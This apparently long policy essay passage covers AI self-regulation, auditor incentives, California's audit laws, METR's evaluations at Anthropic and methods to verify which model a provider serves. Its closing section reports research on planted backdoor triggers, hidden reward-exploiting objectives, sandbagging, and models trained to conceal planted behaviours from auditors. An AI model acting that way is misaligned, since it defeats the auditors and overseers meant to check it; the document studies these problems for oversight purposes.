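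The open-weight rule would restrict organizations such as the Inference Cooperative, which trains no models and so could never qualify for membership or vote on a rule. The cooperative offers models that Chinese companies developed, and in the United States it could use only the versions on the register. A body in which the cooperative's members have no vote would therefore decide which models they could use.

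### Can a private body hold public power?

American courts let Congress enlist private bodies only if a public authority makes the final decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI industry body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would face the same legal challenge.

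Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being properly appointed officers of the United States. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument to a court in a pending case. FINRA still operates, so for now the argument poses a risk to a FINRA-like regulator for AI but does not rule one out.

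Tighter government control addresses these objections but sacrifices some of the speed and independence that make the model attractive. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how control tightened in finance. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. After gaps appeared, Congress in 1975 gave the SEC much more say over the exchanges' rules and penalties. The article proposes several small private bodies instead of one, each under the agency that knows its field, such as a body for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would write and run the tests, and only the government could block a model. Competition among the bodies might improve the tests, but it would also let developers look for the most lenient examiner, so the article recommends a common federal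 minimum.

### The customers' lawsuit

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, with no general exception for good intentions. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

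The claim looks weak as far as it rests on essays and interviews. Rivals are allowed to hold the same opinion, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law. A private standards body would be easier to attack, because its members would have agreed to something. If SAFA asked all three companies to hold back a model for 30 days, customers could argue that they had lost a month of competition. Common tests and shared warnings about vulnerabilities are much safer legally than a common pause, but the pause is the step Anthropic could not risk taking alone. Trump's signature on the accord does not change the law on this point, though a statute could, as it does for brokers.

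In November, a majority of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about sharing information, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Where the users sit

Hassabis's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The Treasury plan, as Bloomberg described it, would give Wall Street a larger role in setting standards alongside Silicon Valley, because banks fear AI-assisted hacking. Banks are not typical customers, however. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, because they think people won't trust a body that excludes those it affects. In Thomas's plan, the public can comment on draft rules, but the independent governors are not accountable to any particular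 group outside the body.

Thomas would also limit the body to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that escape control. Its remit would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not the secretly weakened answers of Fable 5 or the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The full FINRA design is a form of public oversight. Congress would create the organization, an agency would approve its rules and courts would hear appeals, while the industry would supply the money and much of the knowledge. The organization would be independent of the government mainly because a president could not dismiss its board, though a supervisor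 who answers to the president could still reject its rules. SAFA and the accord are more private, and neither can force an unwilling developer to do anything.

FINRA also lets an investor with a complaint require a brokerage to go to arbitration in FINRA's forum, even if their contract doesn't provide for it. Thomas leaves this out of the AI version. If a developer closes someone's AI assistant account, that person has no such right, and granting it would not require anyone to decide how dangerous a model is.

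## Can independent auditors be relied on when developers pay them?

Each company that signed the White House accord will choose its own outside auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired the following year has a reason to be lenient. California has just passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and other governments are considering similar schemes, so it matters whether rules for auditors can counteract that incentive.

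### A market in verifiers

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed what they called regulatory markets. They developed the idea further in 2023. It works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the result it wants. For example, it might limit how often a model may give useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
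2. Private organisations devise tests and rules to achieve that result, and apply for a licence to use them.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed organisation, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the licensed organisations and takes away the licence of any that fails to deliver the result.

Officials would no longer need to understand every new model, which is hard when AI companies pay engineers far more than governments do. A verifier that found a way to test a model in a day instead of a month would win clients, so verifiers would have a reason to improve their tests. England regulates lawyers in a similar way. Its Legal Services Board oversees several regulators, and some firms can choose between them.

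The weakness is in the third step, because a developer may choose the verifier that asks the fewest questions. Suppose a verifier earns the same yearly profit, m, from each of its n clients, and that a client who gets a bad report leaves. An honest bad report then costs the verifier m. If it writes a good report instead, the government finds out with probability p and takes away a licence worth n × m. Dishonesty is a bad bet only if

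p × n × m > m, or p > 1/n.

A verifier with 200 clients will report honestly if the government catches one false report in 200. But there are only about five leading developers, and a verifier that worked for all of them would be honest only if the government caught more than one false report in five. If the verifier had two clients, the government would have to catch more than one in two. This calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which keep many auditors honest, but it suggests that light supervision might be enough for hospital chatbot verifiers with hundreds of clients, while verifiers of frontier models would need much closer supervision.

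### The trial in Gujarat

The best test of whether auditors can be relied on when the companies they audit pay them comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who measures the plant's waste water and chimney gases and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

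The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. The system worked badly anyway. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

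Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen by lot, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
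- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

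Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they looked plausible. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, which lowers the figure to about 6%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

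Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest but clear fall relative to how much plants differ. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. An accurate report could lead the board to close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but that evidence did not come from the random assignment. The payments came from funds raised for the study, so it is unclear who would pay in a permanent scheme. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit at all, although the board could have closed them for it.

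The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries, but they cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

An AI audit is harder to repeat than a water test. A second team could ask a model the same dangerous questions and compare the answers, much as the colleges retook samples. But a judgement about whether a company's security is good enough would be harder to repeat, since two honest experts may disagree.

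### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for a higher credential as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Neither law requires developers to be audited.

Under the statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. This means an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a general study of a model's abilities might not count. Registered auditors have to keep their records for ten years and may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. They also have to follow rules on independence:

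- They can't audit a system that they helped to design or run.
- They can't have a business or financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- They can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't look for a job at the company while it lasts.

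An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, they can take one the day after the audit ends, unless the state adds a stricter standard.

SB 813 is the closest California has come to a regulatory market. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's official source. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria covering the expertise and independence of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

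The enacted law lacks two essential parts of Hadfield and Clark's design. Developers don't have to buy anything, and the state doesn't set the result that a model must achieve. Instead, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A version that the California Assembly analysed included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law has no such standard.

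Legislators also removed the main reward for an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over an injury or property damage proved otherwise. The enacted law makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

A law firm writes on Mondaq that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This seems right, but an injured person's lawyer will also ask what the audit found. A developer that ignored its auditor's warning could be worse off than one that never asked for an audit, and that risk may deter the companies that most need auditing.

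A stronger legal reward for certification would persuade more developers to seek it, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. The 2025 draft would have created that danger without any of Gujarat's safeguards. The final law avoids most of the danger by offering little reward, but this also gives developers less reason to seek audits.

Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the work forward. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and open the register of auditors during 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026, drawn up with national experts, on four stronger measures:

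- placing IVOs inside the offices of frontier developers;
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- widening incident reports to include loss of control over a model.

Requiring developers to have their safety frameworks verified would give auditors the customers they lack. It would also make the choice of verifier much more important, because companies that would otherwise have avoided an audit would look for an easy one.

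Other governments have been more cautious. Connecticut has chosen a pilot and Virginia a study, while the federal FRONTIER Act would have to pass a deadlocked Congress. A state could use a pilot to compare two systems, assigning verifiers by lot to some developers and letting others choose their own, as in Gujarat, before deciding which to make permanent.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, avoids part of the problem of developers paying their auditors. It is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But companies give it free access to their models, which it needs for both research and evaluations, and they decide whether to grant that access.

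Developers have given METR more access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its unredacted drafts and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to those conclusions.

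Despite this dependence on access, METR (2026) said publicly in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. Anthropic invited METR back, but a company that dislikes criticism could choose not to.

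On 15 October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to remove sensitive findings from what they publish (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership to sell Claude to businesses since December 2025. If Accenture did covered audits of Anthropic in California, the state would have to decide whether that partnership impaired Accenture's judgement.

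### The evidence Anthropic removed

The fullest outside inspection of an AI developer so far lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed METR staff its training data on progress, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and let them interview its researchers. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a sudden acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them.

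METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish these main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

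The terms of access at least allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic also had a serious reason for the removals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". If acceleration is the danger, publishing that evidence could add to it. McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

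But the secrecy matters more here than it would in a simple test, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of it, and other experts might have reached a different estimate. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Earlier secrecy was more limited. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, it found five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It assessed whether the redactions were reasonable in scope, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any substantial disagreement. These are good questions, but METR could only publish its answers, and Anthropic still decided what to remove.

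The inspection did produce one useful correction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated how much AI was accelerating progress. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

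Another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on standards for such inspections. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI and its collaborators proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access and must take a lot on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR had unusually deep access for eleven weeks but still relied on Anthropic to show it the right evidence, so its assessment was well short of the highest level.

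### Gujarat's safeguards, applied to AI

California's laws and METR's work at Anthropic each have some of the safeguards from the Gujarat trial:

| | Gujarat trial | California's laws | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | The developer | Anthropic invites METR |
| Who pays | Central fund, flat fee | The developer, whatever the result | Donors; Anthropic supplies access and free use of models |
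| Who repeats the work | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, unless the state investigates | Nobody |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None | Reputation |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The developer | The public, without the removed evidence |

California has mostly adopted the kind of safeguards that Gujarat had before the trial, such as qualifications, independence rules and the threat of removal from a register. But under Gujarat's old system, every report went to the regulator. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the report to the developer, and doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access. It would be useful for the public to know about these gaps, but only the developer is sure to see the report. An IVO's annual report to the state covers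 its methods, funding and governance, but not its findings about particular models.

The law's ten-year rule on records could support something like Gujarat's repeat checks. The state can obtain information and find out what an auditor relied on, but only after it receives a complaint. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings even if nobody complained.

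A repeat check would also reduce the problem with METR's hidden evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could redo part of METR's analysis in private and publish only whether it agreed. The public would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation, and nobody would need to release Anthropic's secrets. The drawback is that Anthropic would have to trust more outsiders with sensitive information, but it is already in talks with several other evaluators.

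Random assignment is harder to copy than a central fund, because Gujarat's scheme could draw on dozens of audit firms, whereas few organisations can judge a frontier model well. If three were qualified and one of them was weak, a third of the draws would go to that one. The levy on computing power that Thomas proposed for an industry regulator could pay for audits too. Developers would then have no power over the fee, even where they still had some say in the choice of auditor.

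### What users can do

Neither Californian law gives users a part in choosing an auditor. SB 813 requires the agency to consult "as appropriate with any of" nine kinds of interested party. The list includes consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but the agency could comply by talking only to auditors and AI companies. It must also set up working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies but need not include anyone representing users.

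Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor through the state's website. Users will seldom know enough to do so, because they have no right to read the audit. An auditor's own employees are more likely to notice that a colleague has ignored a bad result, and the law protects them if they report it.

If auditors were chosen at random, users wouldn't need to vote on which one to hire. A vote on what the auditors look for would be more useful. Safety experts and engineers will concentrate on weapons and runaway models, while users might also want to know whether a company keeps their conversations longer than it promised or secretly weakens some answers. An auditor with access to the company's records could check both.

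The agency could add users to its working groups now, because the law sets only a minimum membership. It could probably also restore the 12-month ban on taking a job with an audited company, since AB 1405 lets it adopt further independence standards. But only the legislature can require developers to be audited.

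## Can outsiders tell which model is running?

An auditor's report describes the model the auditor tested. If the operator serves different weights under the same name the next day, the report no longer applies to the model people are using, and neither does any vote or contract that relied on it. Operators have an ordinary reason to make this swap, because a smaller model, or the same model at lower numerical precision, costs less to run and gives answers that look much the same.

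Researchers can check whether the running model is the approved one in three ways: comparing answers, having chips report what they have loaded, and attaching a mathematical proof to each answer. These methods don't show whether the approved model behaves well, which someone has to judge by examining the model itself.

### Comparing answers

A tester can send prompts to the service, run the approved model on the same prompts, and check whether both sets of answers could come from the same model. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a language model's output is partly random.

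Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where both had the same character. Their measure is

difference = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service),

where A is the average number of matches between two answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose two reference answers match at 10 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, all three averages are about 10 and the difference is about 0. If the service runs a more repetitive version, its answers might match one another at 14 positions and the reference at only 9, which gives 10 + 14 − 18 = 6. To find out how large a difference luck alone can produce, the researchers compared the reference with itself many times.

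In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected lowered precision or a hidden watermark 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tried it on 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. The test can't identify the cause, which could be a cheaper setting, a watermark or a software mistake. Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed the connection and did not show the company the results before publication.

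A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose prompts have no recognisable pattern.

Honest providers also make detection harder, because they choose different settings and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. It runs the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is, adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, and counts those that are still very surprising. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. In the company's own comparison, both earlier tests missed swaps at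 that rate every time.

In one worrying failure in those trials, the test never detected a 10% swap under ordinary use when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Anthropic's hidden weakening of some Claude Fable 5 answers would have been far rarer than any swap in the trials.

These tests need no help from the provider, but they do need a trustworthy reference. If the weights are open, the tester can run the model as the reference. If they are closed, the only reference is the developer's official service, which is still enough to check resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resellers with official services and found that one reseller's answers sold as GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. To check OpenAI itself, a tester could only compare its current answers with earlier ones, which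 can show a change but not whether anyone approved it.

### Letting the chip report what it runs

The protected chip areas that keep some of the Inference Cooperative's chats private have a second use, because the computer's owner can't alter the software inside them either. The chip measures that software at start-up and signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation. Tinfoil, one of the cooperative's hosts, has built a model service on it. The company's own accounts, Tinfoil (2026) and Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, describe these steps:

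1. Tinfoil computes a fingerprint of the weights, a 32-byte code that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone can repeat this for a public model.
2. The fingerprint goes into a settings file. An automated build then publishes the measurements that a correct server should produce in a public log, to which entries can be added but not altered.
3. When the server starts, its processor measures the firmware, operating system and settings, and signs the result. The server won't start unless the Nvidia chips are in their protected mode too.
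4. The weights load after start-up, when the processor has finished measuring. The operating system therefore checks every block of the file against the fingerprint and refuses any that doesn't match.
5. Before sending a prompt, the user's software verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the log, and confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the measured server.

The slowdown is small once a model has loaded. Tinfoil found that models take about 80% longer to load from a fast drive but then answer at full speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that Nvidia's protected mode slows a small model by under 7% and a large one by close to zero.

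Larger companies use similar systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and in June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google's data centres. *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Apple publishes the software for inspection and keeps a ledger of the Google machines involved. The model developer Cohere also documents a check that customers can run on its hosted service.

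Users of such a service still have to trust several parties, including the chip maker, whose keys and designs have to be sound. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantees of protected hardware don't always hold in practice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic runs Claude on both.

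Someone also has to read the published code, because a signature shows only that the server runs it. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), catching a log operator who cheats requires other parties, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what the log shows each of them. Some newer logs run on protected hardware instead, so outsiders must trust the chip again.

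The log makes a change visible but doesn't prevent it. Tinfoil's router, which directs requests to the right server, accepts the latest release Tinfoil has published for each model, so the company can replace a model as long as it does so openly. Apple goes further by having its devices connect only to software it has approved. The same mechanism could enforce a joint decision. If a council of users and auditors held the approval key, or every release needed several signatures, an operator couldn't install a new version alone. Urgent repairs would also be slower, as with a model divided among institutions.

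Attestation works with closed weights, but users can then confirm only that they get the same weights every time. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the auditor's tests inside protected hardware too, which would tie the scores to the weights' fingerprint. Users could then check that the server had loaded the weights that earned those scores, without the developer revealing the weights.

### Proving each answer

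A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers, and there is a quick way to test a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the server claims that table M times list x gives list y. The checker picks a list of random numbers, r, and tests whether

(r × M) × x = r × y.

If any number in y is wrong, the two sides are almost never equal. For a table of 16,384 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 268 million steps and this comparison takes about 33,000. But computing r × M takes as long as the full multiplication.

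Merbaum and colleagues avoid that overhead by encoding the weights once, so that any error spreads across many rows. The user's device then checks a few rows chosen at random and does the lighter parts of the computation itself. A laptop without a graphics chip produced 7 to 15 verified tokens (words or word fragments) a second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model too large for it to run alone. The server did almost no extra work. But the laptop had a fast university connection, and the method works only with public weights.

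If the weights are closed, the provider has to produce a proof that doesn't reveal them. Anthropic and several partners released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches a proof to each reply, and anyone with the fingerprint, prompt and reply can check the proof.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor about 20 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as a standard server needs to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, zkLLM, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports needed 388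 seconds for a single answer from a model with 7 billion parameters.

Another obstacle besides cost is that the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services use different arithmetic and choose partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the provable version and none matched it at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to change its service before it could prove which model it runs. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a real conversation contains, and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Anthropic has not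 announced plans to use it with Claude.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers more of the reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. On two of the three models tested, the whole-number version scored within two points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so switching a service to it may not hurt quality much. But Sable doesn't hide the weights well enough for closed models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

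Providers wouldn't have to prove everything. If an outsider chose one reply in 1,000 after the provider had sent it, proofs at FlashProve's ratio would add about 7% to the computing bill. A provider that swapped 1% of its replies would get through 1,000 such checks undetected with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 23,000 attempts. The provider would have to run the provable version for everyone, and a missing proof would have to count as a breach.

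Song, an independent researcher, proposes leaving the service unchanged and proving that a random sample of the steps used to produce each reply was computed correctly. The proof would also cover the hidden system prompt and the amount of reasoning the provider had promised. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch crude cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. Stricter settings require up to 6.6 times the resources. So far the complete system has proved replies only from small models.

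| Method | Who must cooperate | Cost | Whom users still trust | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Nobody, if the weights are public | Under a dollar per audit | The tester | Only for checking resellers, or for noticing a change |
| Attestation | The host and the chip maker | Slower loading, then under 7% | Chip makers, and whoever reads the code and watches the log | Yes, if someone has examined the weights |
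| Proofs with hidden weights (FlashProve) | The provider | About 72 to 94 times the computing | Whoever links the fingerprint to the approved model | Yes |
| Checks on the user's device (*Maverick*) | The host | Almost nothing for the host, more work for the user | The published weights and the checking software | No |

### The right model can still behave badly

All these methods would accept a harmful model as long as it was the approved one. Checks on the system prompt have the same limit. If the operator includes the prompt in what the chip measures, users can tell when it changes, and this check would have immediately exposed the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025. But a fingerprint of a secret prompt doesn't reveal its contents. A prompt with an instruction to favour the operator's own products would still have a valid fingerprint, so someone outside the company has to read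 the prompt and decide whether it is fair.

Harmful behaviour in a model's weights is harder to find, because nobody can read it from the weights. A developer, or an employee with access to the training data, could train a model to act normally until it sees a particular phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one.

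Researchers test auditors by planting such behaviour in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed.

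Later results were less encouraging. In December 2025 Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably, even with access to the weights. Its most promising method was to train a model briefly on a correct answer, which restored hidden abilities but sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform.

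*AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or quiet opposition to AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, partly by rewriting any answer that gave them away. They then had an AI agent investigate the models. Its success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted, and some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident or that a skilled attacker hides, so none of these success rates is a reliable estimate of how likely a real audit is to find a real problem.
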